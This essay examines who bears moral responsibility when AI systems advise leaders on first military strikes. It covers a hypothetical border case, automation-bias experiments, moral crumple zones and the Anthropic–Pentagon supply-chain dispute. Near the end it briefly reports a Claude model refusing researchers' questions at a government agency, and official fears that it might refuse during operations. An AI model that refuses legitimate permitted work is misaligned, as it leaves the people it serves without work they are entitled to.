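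Shaviro, in *Statistical Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice*, considers the suggestion that statistics merely make the risk of error more obvious. A case with a visible 4% risk of error looks worse than one that relies on an eyewitness whose unreliability nobody has measured. He does not think obviousness alone could support a strong moral distinction, though he finds the intuition persistent. Whether or not it explains this intuition, the suggestion matters for warning systems. A leader who acts on a printed 82% may look more reckless than one who trusts a general's unmeasured confidence, even if the general is wrong more often. Leaders who fear blame might then prefer a screen that displays "attack likely" to one that displays a number.

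In the border case, the question about innocence is whether the system would have shown 82% even if no attack had been coming. Evidently it would, because an exercise also moves launchers out of their base. An intercepted order to fire at dawn would be much stronger evidence, since such an order is unlikely during a routine exercise. A figure based mainly on how other armies behaved before other wars also resembles the pellet count, because it reflects how states behave in general more than what this neighbour intends.

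*Reasonable Doubt and Reasonable Priors* (2025) offers a test that suits such figures better. A juror should ask whether any reasonable starting probability, not just her own, would leave enough doubt to acquit. The two analysts described earlier, whose base rates put the chance of attack after a single alert at 71% and 4.5%, would reach 99% and 69% after a second independent alert. Both would be at about 99% only after a third. An agency could apply this test by reporting the lowest probability that any reasonable analyst would give, without deciding which analyst is right.

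Two differences between a first strike and a trial count against applying the criminal standard unchanged. A state that holds back may leave a city exposed to attack, whereas a court that acquits a guilty man does not, and the state may have no time to collect better evidence. But the soldiers it would strike are not accused of any crime, and most have no say in whether their government attacks. It seems reasonable to require evidence specific to this neighbour and this attack whenever there is time to look for it.

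### Pre-emption

The philosopher Michael Walzer proposed a well-known test for striking first in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He thought a state need not wait for the first shot, but he rejected preventive wars against distant dangers. A state may strike first when:

- the other side has shown a clear intention to do harm;
- it is actively preparing, so that the intention is a real danger; and
- waiting, or doing anything other than fighting, would greatly increase the risk.

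Walzer considered Israel's first strike against Egypt in 1967 legitimate, although he thought Egypt's president might have been happy to get his way without a war. His test for a legitimate first strike therefore does not require certainty that the other side would have attacked.

An estimate of 82% is mainly evidence that the other side is preparing to attack. It may support a guess about intention, but Walzer wanted an intention that others could recognise, such as a public threat. It doesn't measure how much waiting would add to the danger. A 95% chance of an attack that the state could easily repel may not justify a first strike, while a 60% chance of one that would destroy its air force on the ground might. In the border case, the system expected an attack within a day, which left time for a telephone call, so the strike clearly fails Walzer's test.

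The harder case at the start is a closer call because the neighbour refused to talk. Even there, the prime minister would need to show that raising an alert, dispersing her forces or evacuating the border towns would have left her country in much greater danger. If she can show that, the test permits the strike on the evidence she had, and the deaths are a terrible accident. If she never asked about those alternatives, the 90% estimate does little to excuse her.

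### Forecasting what force will lead to

A leader also has to predict what her own strike will cause. Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, considers two principles from just war theory that depend on such forecasts. Under the "reasonable prospect of success" principle, a state should not start a war it is unlikely to win, given how much harm wars do. The "probability of escalation" principle discourages limited force, such as a single missile strike, when a wider war is likely to follow. Renic thinks the apparent fit between these principles and software that deals in probabilities is mostly misleading.

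Renic argues that success in war has no common measure. For Ukraine it could mean retaking Crimea, recovering everything Russia has seized since 2022, or surviving as an independent country, so past wars offer few comparable cases. Morale, will and luck are also hard to measure. In 2011, a system would surely have predicted, correctly, that NATO would win a quick military victory in Libya, but it would not have prompted anyone to ask whether the country would fall apart afterwards. Renic also fears that working through a screen encourages people to act for the sake of acting, as goalkeepers tend to dive for a penalty when they could stand still. He worries most that leaders will get used to treating war as a technical problem and stop asking what it is for.

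The objection about success hardly applies to the 82%, because a missile attack within a day either happens or doesn't. The point about escalation is more damaging, because the prime minister had an estimate of what the neighbour would do if she waited, but none of what it would do after a strike. The second estimate would be harder to produce, since it depends on how frightened and angry people would react to a strike that has not happened yet. Without it, she could not know how bad a mistaken strike would be, or even whether a correct one would make her country safer.

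An obvious reply to Renic is that people forecast wars badly without machines, and he concedes this at length. Governments have repeatedly overestimated their chances of victory and underestimated their losses, and have gone to war out of revenge, fear and frustration. In February 2022, Russian and Western experts widely expected Ukraine's resistance to collapse quickly. If leaders are this unreliable, refusing better forecasts could lead to more deaths.

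The concession weakens Renic's argument against using the estimates more than his argument about how they change the people who use them. But it doesn't show that software would do better, because nobody has fairly compared software with people on decisions to start a war. Some of the human failures also involved too much trust in numbers. In Renic's own example, Vietnam, American officials relied on statistics that were often inaccurate or irrelevant, and underestimated how long North Vietnam was willing to fight.

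He recommends building time into the process for people to weigh political, legal and moral questions, even if this slows decisions. The crisis cell in the border case had that time, but the advice is much harder to follow when a leader believes missiles are already in the air.

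## What the person who approves the recommendation can and cannot do

If something goes wrong, investigators will treat the leader's approval as a decision. It was really one only if she had time to think, information from outside the system, the competence to disagree with it and the freedom to refuse. Time and freedom give her control over the decision, and information and competence let her know what she is approving.

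People who approve strikes may lack all four. In September 2026, witnesses raised this concern at a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission in the US Congress. Military Times quotes Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, as saying that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control".

### What approval requires

Mysyshyn told the hearing that AI had cut some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes. She doubted that a person supervising several systems could always spot a wrong recommendation in time to stop it. In *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, the philosopher Thomas Simpson imagines a more extreme case, in which a ship's gun must hit 1,000 incoming targets within five seconds and fires only while an operator holds down a button. That gives her five thousandths of a second per target. She is in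 the loop, but Simpson doubts that she is responsible for any mistakes. He thinks the armed force would be exploiting her if it put her there to have someone to hold liable.

Heads of government usually have more time than that, and sometimes they waste it. The prime minister in the border case had only twenty minutes mostly by her own choice, so the lack of time does little to excuse her.

She also needs information from outside the system, because looking at the same screen again does not check what it shows. The hearing opened with an example from Iraq in 2004, when an American squad leader, Nick Ellison, saw two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one of them, saw that he was panicking and told his soldiers to hold their fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. A written report of two men and a machine gun would have supported shooting them.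 A prime minister is much further from the launchers than Ellison was from the car, and nearly everything she knows about them comes through her intelligence agency. The notice of the exercise was valuable because it came by another route.

Software can also reduce the number of people who see the evidence for themselves. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used an AI targeting system, the Maven Smart System, to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war. The corps needed twenty people, while the earlier cell had needed more than 2,000 support staff. This leaves far fewer people who might notice that something looks odd.

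To be competent to disagree, the person approving the recommendation has to know both the subject and how the system tends to fail. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told the hearing that small changes in a statistical system's inputs can produce very different outputs, which someone used to ordinary software might not expect. A prime minister needs someone in the room who knows the system's record of false alarms and will speak up about it. She can't be an expert on neural networks herself and doesn't have to be.

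The approver's freedom to refuse a recommendation depends partly on the rules she works under. Kahn and colleagues point out that an armed force might order its staff to trust an AI more than its accuracy warrants. The resulting mistakes would be the fault of the senior people who wrote the procedure, even if the operator had no bias.

How much the approver can do also depends on the options. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) warn against pseudo-choices, which appear on the screen but leave the user no meaningful decision. In their experiment on supervising a delivery drone, participants could reject every proposed action but did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because rejecting them all did nothing to save the drone. A list of three strikes and "take no action" would put a frightened prime minister in much the same position. She would have more freedom if the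 list also included dispersing her forces and telephoning the neighbouring government.

### How often people follow wrong advice

Automation bias takes two forms. People may fail to act because the machine gave no alert, or they may act on an alert that was wrong. Most of the relevant experiments test only the second form. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when it is reliable.

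In one of the largest studies, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn used 2022 data from about 9,000 adults in nine countries who were asked to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge each aircraft by features such as the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, they then received advice and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random, and participants were told that it came from either an AI or a human analyst.

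Knowing a little about AI seemed to make people more willing to follow it. Participants with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after its advice about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% for those with somewhat more and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. Changing an answer is sensible when the advice is right, so these percentages measure how much people relied on the AI, not how often it misled them.

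Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains US Army officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the 2022 survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. To measure automation bias, they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. The cadets followed wrong advice from the AI in 3.9% of these rounds and the civilians in 9.0%. The advice was wrong about half the time, and when it was, the cadets followed it in 8.3% of rounds and the civilians in 18.2%, after adjusting for age, sex, attitudes to AI and skill at the task.

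The cadets also paid more attention to how well developers had tested the source of the advice. They changed their answers 8.5% of the time when told the source had been thoroughly tested, and 4.6% when told it was still in testing. The civilians barely distinguished between the two.

Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which Kahn and colleagues take as evidence that algorithm aversion is much more common than automation bias. The 45% figure is probably too high. They say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant, but they counted 516 trials for the cadets, nearly all of the roughly 520 easier rounds in which cadets received AI advice. Many of the "rejections" may therefore have come from cadets who kept an answer that was already right.

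The study's results are encouraging about training, but they can't show that training caused the difference between the cadets and the civilians. The cadets were already much better at the task in the practice rounds, where they got 77% correct against the civilians' 52%. The two surveys were also three years apart, and the public had gained experience with AI in between. The cadets were students in their early twenties who took part for a small amount of course credit. Few of them had probably commanded anyone in a crisis, and the ministers who approve a first strike may have had no military training.

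Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found far more deference. Before the task, they showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike. Participants then saw a rapid series of aerial images, each marked for about two thirds of a second with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which it had carried. After the participant answered, a robot agreed or disagreed, and the participant answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes, but not that it would agree or disagree regardless of the truth.

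| | 135 students, in a laboratory | 423 American adults, online |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed their decision about killing when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy before the robot's advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after it disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The online participants ended up less accurate than a coin toss. Their first answers were usually right, so the robot was usually wrong when it disagreed with them, but they deferred to it about two thirds of the time.

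This was less foolish than it sounds, because participants were only about 55% confident in their first answers, never learned whether earlier ones had been correct, and thought the robot was better at the task than they were. Changing their minds would often have been reasonable if the robot had been better. Their mistake was to assume without evidence that it was competent. They were also less willing to change "civilians" to "enemies" than the reverse, which is somewhat reassuring because it suggests that it may be harder to persuade people to kill than to hold back.

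The rates in the two studies aren't strictly comparable, but the difference is large. It is probably due largely to the fact that the cadets could compare each aircraft with a guide, while Holbrook and colleagues' participants had only a fading memory. If so, access to independent evidence may matter at least as much as training. A prime minister looking at an 82% estimate that nobody can explain is in a position more like that of the participants with the robot than that of the cadets.

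She may even be worse off than the participants in both studies, who had to commit to an answer before they received advice. A minister often sees the recommendation first and has no earlier judgement to defend. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see what the AI recommends. They also caution that their task did not resemble real military procedures and that researchers still need to test people with relevant expertise. These studies therefore provide some evidence about future officers identifying aircraft, but none about experienced commanders or leaders deciding whether to start a war.

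### Advice that is usually better than one's own judgement

A reliable system creates a different problem, because people come to trust it and check it less. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varies.

Some of its best advice may also look wrong. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program made by DeepMind, played the board game Go against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Its 37th move in the second game shocked the expert commentators. The program estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would have played it, but the move was crucial to its victory. Simpson calls this quality "unpredictable brilliance", and he expects militaries to want it from systems that advise commanders, because an enemy will not expect such moves either.

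Simpson gives the example of a system that advises a commander to send a tank into a town where she would normally send soldiers on foot. The advice looks dangerous because tanks are vulnerable to infantry in streets. It may rest on strong evidence that there are no enemy infantry nearby and that only a tank could reach a vital bridge in time, but she cannot see that evidence. If she overrides the advice, she can defend her decision by ordinary military standards but may lose the bridge. If she follows it, she may send the crew to their deaths for a reason she never understood. Simpson notes that nobody will ever know what would have happened if she had chosen differently.

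A leader can look negligent afterwards for either following the system's warning or overruling it. Suppose that the system judges correctly whether an attack is coming 90% of the time and the leader 75% of the time, that their errors are independent, and that an attack is coming in 200 of 400 crises. In 60 of the 400, the system will warn of an attack when the leader thinks none is coming. The system will be right in 45 of these cases and the leader in 15.

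If the approver always defers to the system, she will order 15 strikes by mistake, and each time investigators will ask why she ignored her own doubts. If she always overrides it, she will miss 45 attacks, and they will ask why she trusted her own judgment over a system with a much better record. Either question will sound damning, even though she applied her policy consistently.

Whether a leader should defer to the system or hold back when she disagrees with its warning depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If a mistaken strike is four times as bad as a missed attack, 15 mistaken strikes are worse than 45 missed attacks (60 against 45), so she should hold back. If the two mistakes are equally bad, she should defer. A system's greater accuracy doesn't automatically oblige a leader to obey it. If she has formed her view independently, her disagreement is evidence that lowers the chance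 of an attack from 90% to 75%.

Simpson favours more deference. A commander can judge an unexpected recommendation only by the system's general reliability, and establishing that is mainly the job of the people who tested and approved it. He concludes that she is not to blame for the consequences as long as she uses the system as directed, but also that she doesn't get the credit if things go well. Once an armed force knows that the system's advice produces better results, he thinks, commanders have a duty to follow it, because they owe their soldiers the lowest risk compatible with the mission. Although a patient may turn down a better treatment because nobody can explain it, a commander may not make that choice for her soldiers.

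This argument is strong when the armed force knows that the system is better. AlphaGo's developers could measure its strength because Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a later version played 4.9 million games against itself. An army can at least test a targeting or logistics system in many exercises, though Simpson admits that a real enemy will adapt in ways that training cannot reproduce. Nobody has comparable evidence for advice on whether to start a war, so the prime minister couldn't rely on other people's approval of the system in the way Simpson describes. His duty-of-care argument also concerns a commander's own soldiers, but a first strike puts the risk on people who never accepted the prime minister's authority.

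Go also differs from war in having an agreed aim. AlphaGo maximised only its chance of winning, so it would choose a 90% chance of a narrow victory over an 89% chance of a large one. When a recommendation to strike looks strange, the leader can't tell from the recommendation alone whether it reflects something she missed or an aim she would reject.

### Whether approvers feel responsible

If leaders treat the machine as the responsible party, as Erskine and Miller fear, they may approve strikes they would have resisted if they had felt the decision was theirs.

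The experiment by Faas and colleagues offers some indirect support. They asked 274 people to supervise a delivery drone through ten emergencies, such as bad weather or a broken camera. An AI removed options that it classified as unsafe, leaving different groups with six, four, two or one to choose from. In the last emergency, every option led to a crash. People with a single option felt less responsible for the crash than those with more, and felt that they had done less to cause it and had known less about what was happening. Having two options was enough to remove most of this effect, and felt responsibility did not differ significantly between people with two, four and six options.

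In the first nine emergencies, the people with one option did make better decisions than everyone else, but cutting the list from six options to two made no significant difference. In this task, then, the support improved safety only when it left people no meaningful choice. This is awkward for anyone who wants a human in the loop both to prevent mistakes and to be accountable for them.

It is less clear whether people shifted the responsibility onto the AI. The paper's abstract reports no change in how participants rated the AI's responsibility, but the paper's statistical tests found a difference between the groups with one option and six. Participants assigned the AI some responsibility, which Faas and colleagues interpret as treating it as a moral agent. But participants may have meant only that the AI helped to cause the crash, since the question did not separate the two senses. They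 were online volunteers with no experience of supervising drones, and a lost parcel is far less serious than a war. The study also measured only how responsible people felt, and a leader who feels less responsible for a strike may be no less to blame for it.

Someone can also accept responsibility and still be unready to act. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes research on drivers of self-driving cars. The drivers generally said they accepted responsibility for the car, but the more they trusted the automation, the less likely they were to keep track of the road well enough to take over. A minister who says the decision is hers alone may be just as unprepared to depart from the recommendation.

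Some evidence points against Erskine and Miller's fear. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military ethical decisions, participants often doubted that a machine could understand right and wrong. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None of those with a robot adviser mentioned following it blindly, although people rarely describe themselves that way. Another participant considered the AI useful for intelligence but not for advice. That distinction may protect less than it seems to, because a ranked list can look like intelligence but contain a hidden value judgement.

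### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries about the opposite error, where others put too much responsibility on a human. She calls this a moral crumple zone, after the front of a car, which collapses in an accident to protect the people inside. The person nearest to an automated system is held responsible for its failure despite having little control over it, which shields the system and the organisation behind it from blame. Simpson's gunner, who has to hold down the button, would be in this position if a court convicted her for one of the thousand shots.

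Experiments on blame suggest that the public may help to put people in that position. *In the loop, out of sync* (2026) reports two online experiments in which a total of 780 people read about a hospital where an AI system wrongly gave a patient low priority, and the patient died. They then rated the responsibility of the AI, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the board that commissioned it.

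The first experiment, with 260 people, varied the nurse's role. Some participants read that she had to authorise each of the system's decisions, others that she could step in when necessary, and the rest that she had no control once the system was running. Participants held her about equally responsible in the first two roles, although regulators care a good deal about the difference between them. Ratings of her responsibility differed greatly when she had no control, and ratings for the IT staff and the board differed too, though less. Ratings of the AI's responsibility hardly changed.

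The second experiment, with 520 people, also varied how well the hospital had set up the system. In the good version, the system responded to the reasons that the staff would consider decisive, and at least one person understood its capabilities and limits, as some philosophers require for meaningful human control. When the hospital failed to meet these conditions, participants blamed the IT staff and the board more, but they didn't blame the nurse any less.

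Blaming the nurse could be fair if she could have noticed the error but missed it. If the bad design made the error impossible for her to catch, the participants put her in a moral crumple zone even as they recognised that her superiors were at fault. People might assign blame differently if the person approving were an army officer or a head of government, or if the outcome were a war rather than one death. Still, the finding gives organisations a reason to be cautious about adding an approval step, because people may blame whoever holds that role whether or not that person can do anything useful in it.

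In the same case, leaders may feel too little responsibility before a strike, as Erskine and Miller worry, and the public may put too much on someone else afterwards, as Elish worries. The prime minister in the border case is unlikely to become a crumple zone, since she had twenty minutes, a telephone and the power to say no. Suppose, though, that a duty officer had to confirm the system's warning before it went to the crisis cell, with only thirty seconds to decide, no access to the foreign ministry's notices and orders not to hold back any warning above 80%. Because his name would be on the confirmation, a government looking for someone to dismiss would find him long before it found the person who had set the base rate.

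## How responsibility divides among developers, integrators, commanders and states

Most of the people who shaped the 82% estimate in the border case never signed anything, unlike a duty officer who has to confirm a warning. At least seven kinds of people contribute to such a recommendation, and they differ in what they control and what they can know.

| Contributor | What they control | What they can know |
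|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Which images, messages and past crises go into the system | How people collected the data, but often not what others will use it for |
| Model developer | How the system learns and how the company tests it | Error rates on test cases, but little about this neighbour |
| Integrator, who fits the software into the government's systems | What the screen shows and which other sources officials compare it with | The software's weak points and the users' habits |
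| Official who sets the action threshold | How likely an attack must be before a strike tops the list | That there will be false alarms, and very roughly how many |
| Analyst | Which warnings to pass on, and with what doubts | The local situation, but rarely how the system reached its figure |
| Commander | Which military options to present, and how confidently | What the forces can do and whether the threat looks plausible |
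| Political leader | Whether to strike and how long to wait | What her officials tell her, and whatever she thinks to ask |

The prime minister has the most control over the strike and probably the least knowledge of how the estimate was produced. The reverse is true of the developer. In real organisations, one person may fill two of the roles in the table, and a role may go unfilled, for example when everyone leaves the threshold at the supplier's default.

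### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands in 1980. So many officials contribute to what a government does that it is hard, even in principle, to say which of them is responsible for the result.

The result can be terrible even if every contribution is defensible. Suppose the system would put the chance of an attack at 22% if everyone made the more cautious of two reasonable choices. Instead, the data supplier includes more of the mobilisations that led to war, the developer uses the lower of two estimates of the false-alarm rate, a statistician picks the higher base rate, and an analyst counts two overlapping reports separately. Each choice doubles the estimated odds of an attack (the chance that it is coming divided by the chance that it isn't). Together they raise the odds from 0.28 to about 4.5, and the estimated chance from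 22% to 82%.

A single cautious choice by any one of the four would have lowered the estimate to about 69%. That would have prevented the recommendation to strike if the threshold was 80%, but not if it was 60%.

Thompson objected to the common practices of blaming whoever is at the top and blaming the government as a whole. A prime minister's resignation may satisfy parliament but does not correct the base rate, and blaming the whole government lets each official feel that the fault lies elsewhere. He preferred to ask whether each official's act or omission helped to cause the outcome, and whether she acted in ignorance or under compulsion. The statistician bears considerable responsibility if she knew that ministers would rely on her base rate, and much less if her superiors told her it was for a training exercise.

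This is the right way to run an inquiry, but it may leave the families dissatisfied. Mild criticism is fair for a slightly alarmist assumption, but four such criticisms seem inadequate when 140 people died.

### Integrators

When a system like this fails, people tend to blame either a "design fault" or "user error". Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht argue in *Integrators at War* (2025) that these explanations overlook the integrators, who work between the developers and the users. They include project managers, interface designers, lawyers and security experts, and nobody notices them as long as they do their job well. The published version (2026) develops the argument as it applies to decisions to start a war.

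One of its historical examples, the aircraft carrier, is a success, because engineers found ways to make ships and aircraft work together. In the other two, sound technology failed because of how people used it. In 1942, the Japanese navy reused codewords, which helped American codebreakers discover its plan to attack Midway. More recently, senior American officials discussing an imminent operation in Yemen on the messaging app Signal accidentally included a journalist, because one official's phone had automatically stored a wrong number. Nobody had broken the app's encryption. Müller and colleagues think well-trained integrators would have prevented such mistakes, which is plausible but hard to prove.

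In the border case, connecting the warning system to the foreign ministry's notices of exercises would have been an integrator's job. Müller and colleagues mention that an unusual exercise by a neighbouring country might be enough to make a language model fail.

Integrators also have to balance safety against convenience. Users of American military planning software in 2003 kept asking for one simple way to enter information and avoided the more flexible method. The simple screen that ministers want may leave out the base rate and the threshold, but if the screen is too demanding, they may turn to a public chatbot instead. When a government buys an ordinary language model, Müller and colleagues suggest that integrators first ask whether the government should use it for such decisions at all. If it does, they recommend logging the model's inputs and outputs, having several people independently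 verify the advice before any attack, and setting up a central way to switch the model off.

Integrators may know about a problem but lack the authority to fix it. A minister can overrule them, or dismiss them if they are outside consultants, and that threat may keep them quiet. Testing is also difficult, because the system has only a handful of users, all of them powerful, and a change of government may replace them.

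An integrator bears little responsibility if they warned in writing that nobody was checking the exercise notices and the minister overruled them, but shares the blame if they noticed the problem and said nothing. Treating integrators as a separate group mainly helps investigators see whom else to question. It doesn't solve the problem of many hands, because the group contains many people. The division into developers, integrators and users also has no separate category for the official who sets the action threshold.

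The argument relies on historical comparisons and a hypothetical example, not on a documented case of AI being used in a decision to start a war. But it explains well how everyone could do their own job competently and still leave some responsibilities uncovered.

### When no single person could have changed the outcome

With the threshold at 60%, none of the four people in the earlier example could have prevented the recommendation on their own. Philosophers use the term "responsibility void" for an outcome for which no individual is responsible. The clearest examples come from voting.

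Suppose three ministers decide on the strike by majority vote in a secret ballot, and all three vote for it. Each can truthfully say that changing her vote would have made no difference, because the other two votes were enough.

*Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) uses a stricter test, under which a person is responsible for an outcome only if, at some point in the procedure, she could have prevented it whatever the others did. By this test, nobody is responsible even if the vote is 2–1, because no minister could have been sure of stopping the strike on her own.

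The philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees, who wrote about responsibility voids in 2011, have used a broader test of causation from legal scholarship. A vote is a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of votes that was enough for the outcome. Any two of the three votes were enough, and each minister's vote belongs to two of the possible pairs, so by this test all three helped to cause the strike. This seems closer to how people judge committees. If responsibility required a decisive vote, ministers could escape it by ensuring a large majority. Voids may still occur under the broader test, since a minister who helped to cause the strike may have lacked the knowledge that blame requires.

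Naumov and Tao prove that, by their own test, a procedure in which everyone can see what has already happened leaves no responsibility voids only if it is an "elected dictatorship", meaning that however the process unfolds, at some point one person could guarantee either result. In one example, a university dean can decide a question herself or pass it to a committee of three. The dean is always responsible, because she could have settled the matter, while the committee members are never individually responsible. A prime minister who lets her crisis cell vote on a strike that she could have forbidden is likewise responsible for it. Naumov and Tao also report an earlier result by Braham and van Hees, who showed that certain voting procedures without voids must be dictatorships unless responsibility is "fragmented".

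A procedure can also leave nobody responsible for one outcome but not for the other. In Naumov and Tao's simplified account of launching American Minuteman missiles, the president must give the order and two officers must turn their keys at the same moment. All three are responsible for a launch, because each could have stopped it, but nobody is responsible if the missiles aren't launched, because nobody alone could have guaranteed a launch. A government that fears a mistaken strike more than a missed attack might want this arrangement.

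Naumov and Tao add that a responsible person must have known how to prevent the outcome, because the power to prevent it means little without that knowledge. If Alice holds out two straws and Bob draws the short one, he could have avoided it by taking the other, but he had no way of knowing which was which. The prime minister in the border case knew she could prevent the strike by refusing, but she did not know how to prevent a war, because she thought one was probably coming anyway.

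The commander could have refused to order the strike, so there was no responsibility void. But under the test, nobody who shaped the estimate is responsible. None of the developer, the integrator and the official who set the threshold could have ruled out the strike, because the commander might have ordered it even if it had been second on the list. Ensuring that one person is always responsible is therefore a low standard for a procedure to meet.

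### The "accountability horizon"

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, make a bolder claim. They present a proof that, in some groups of people and AI systems, there is no legitimate way to divide responsibility among the individual members. They treat responsibility for an outcome as a total of 1, divided into shares that must meet four conditions:

- A member has a share only if her actions had some causal effect on the outcome.
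- Her share is no larger than the probability of the outcome, given what she did and what she knew at the time.
- At least one member's share is more than trivial.
- The shares add up to 1.

The proof concerns loops in which people respond to AI systems and the systems respond to people. Each AI system has an autonomy score between 0 and 1, which is the product of two measures. One is how often it acts in ways its supervisors would not approve, and the other is how independently of them it forms its estimates. Let a be the lowest score in the loop and n the number of members, human and artificial. For some outcomes, Tibebu and Shemtaga argue, no member can foresee the result with a probability above 1 − a, because part of what drives each system is hidden from the others. The shares therefore add up to at most n × (1 − a), and they can reach 1 only if

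a ≤ 1 − 1/n

In a loop of one person and two AI systems, the limit on autonomy is about 0.67. If autonomy is 0.7, each member can bear at most 0.3 of the responsibility. The three shares then add up to at most 0.9, which leaves at least a tenth of the responsibility unassigned. Extra audits would not help unless they also made the systems less autonomous.

Two of the assumptions the proof needs are doubtful in a crisis. One is that the loop settles into a single stable state, which may not happen if two countries keep answering each other's alerts. The other is that a member can foresee an outcome if and only if she can affect it, but a junior analyst might see a war coming and be unable to do anything about it.

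The theorem also does not cover one-way advice. In one of Tibebu and Shemtaga's examples, 20 government officials review everything that four AI systems produce, and the systems do not react to the officials within the same decision. There is no loop, so the theorem sets no limit on autonomy. The border case is similar if the system delivers an estimate and the prime minister decides. There would be a loop if the system kept revising its recommendations in response to her orders over several days.

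The second condition is the weakest part of the argument, because it caps a person's responsibility for an outcome at the probability they gave it. The prime minister thought there was an 18% chance that no attack was coming, so her share of responsibility for a needless war could be at most 18%. If the screen had shown a 99% chance of an attack, her share could have been at most 1%.

The conditions can contradict each other even when no AI is involved. Suppose a man plays a game that he knows has a 10% chance of killing a passer-by, and it does. He acted alone, so his share has to be 1, but the second condition limits it to 0.1. Most people would say he is fully to blame. His case also undermines the other half of Tibebu and Shemtaga's result, that responsibility can always be divided properly below the limit. Their argument assumes that the members' chances of foreseeing the outcome add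 up to at least 1, and his is only 0.1.

Tibebu and Shemtaga checked their predictions on 3,000 randomly generated groups, and every prediction held. They acknowledge that this tests whether the model is consistent, not whether it describes real systems. Responsibility also need not add up to a fixed total, since the two robbers are both fully to blame. The theorem therefore shows at most that one way of dividing responsibility into individual shares fails, not that nobody is responsible when autonomous systems help to cause a war. Tibebu and Shemtaga themselves say that the impossibility disappears if it is enough for the group as a whole to have caused the outcome.

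### The state as the responsible party

In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that companies and states, unlike crowds, are agents in their own right and that people can hold them responsible. In Pettit's view, others can hold such a group responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can judge the options and controls which one it takes.

Much of their case depends on the fact that a group's judgement can differ from its members'. Suppose a government will strike only if, on each of three questions, at least two of its three ministers answer yes.

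| | Is an attack coming? | Would a strike stop it? | Is there no other way to stop it? | Should we strike? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minister A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Minister B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Minister C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The government strikes even though every minister opposes striking. In a real cabinet, someone would probably notice and object. Officials in different agencies who each answer one question might not notice, especially if software combines their answers and passes on only the recommendation. The judgement that the state should strike then belongs to the state or its procedure, and not to any of the people who answered.

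Holding the state responsible as well as its officials can be useful, because the state still exists after the prime minister leaves office and can compensate the 140 families and change the procedure that let the exercise notice go unread. International law's rules about when a state is responsible do not depend on this philosophical argument.

Holding the state responsible may let individuals escape blame. A state cannot go to prison, its taxpayers bear the cost, and ministers who expect it to take the blame may be less careful. List and Pettit reply that the state and individuals can be responsible at once. The state may be to blame for having no system for comparing warnings with notices of exercises, the prime minister for not asking, and the official for leaving the notice unread. Although this answers the concern in principle, an official apology may in practice end the search for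 responsible individuals, so an inquiry into the state's failures should also record who made which decision.

### What a developer can refuse

A company that sells a model to the armed forces may try to limit its responsibility by forbidding certain uses. A dispute between the US Department of Defense and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has tested how far a supplier can restrict use. Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026), the Pentagon insisted on using Claude for any lawful purpose and would not let a private vendor dictate how. In February 2026, after negotiations broke down, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. In March, Defense Secretary Pete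 Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, which excluded it from the department's contracts.

In August, Judge Rita Lin in California overturned one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. According to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*, she found that the company had no backdoor access to models deployed in national security systems. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges did not read the second law as requiring a hostile motive. They accepted the department's fear that soldiers might die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency,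 though Anthropic later resolved such problems.

The courts also saw the developer's control differently. By the time of the appeals ruling, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after delivery. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the appeals court considered it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

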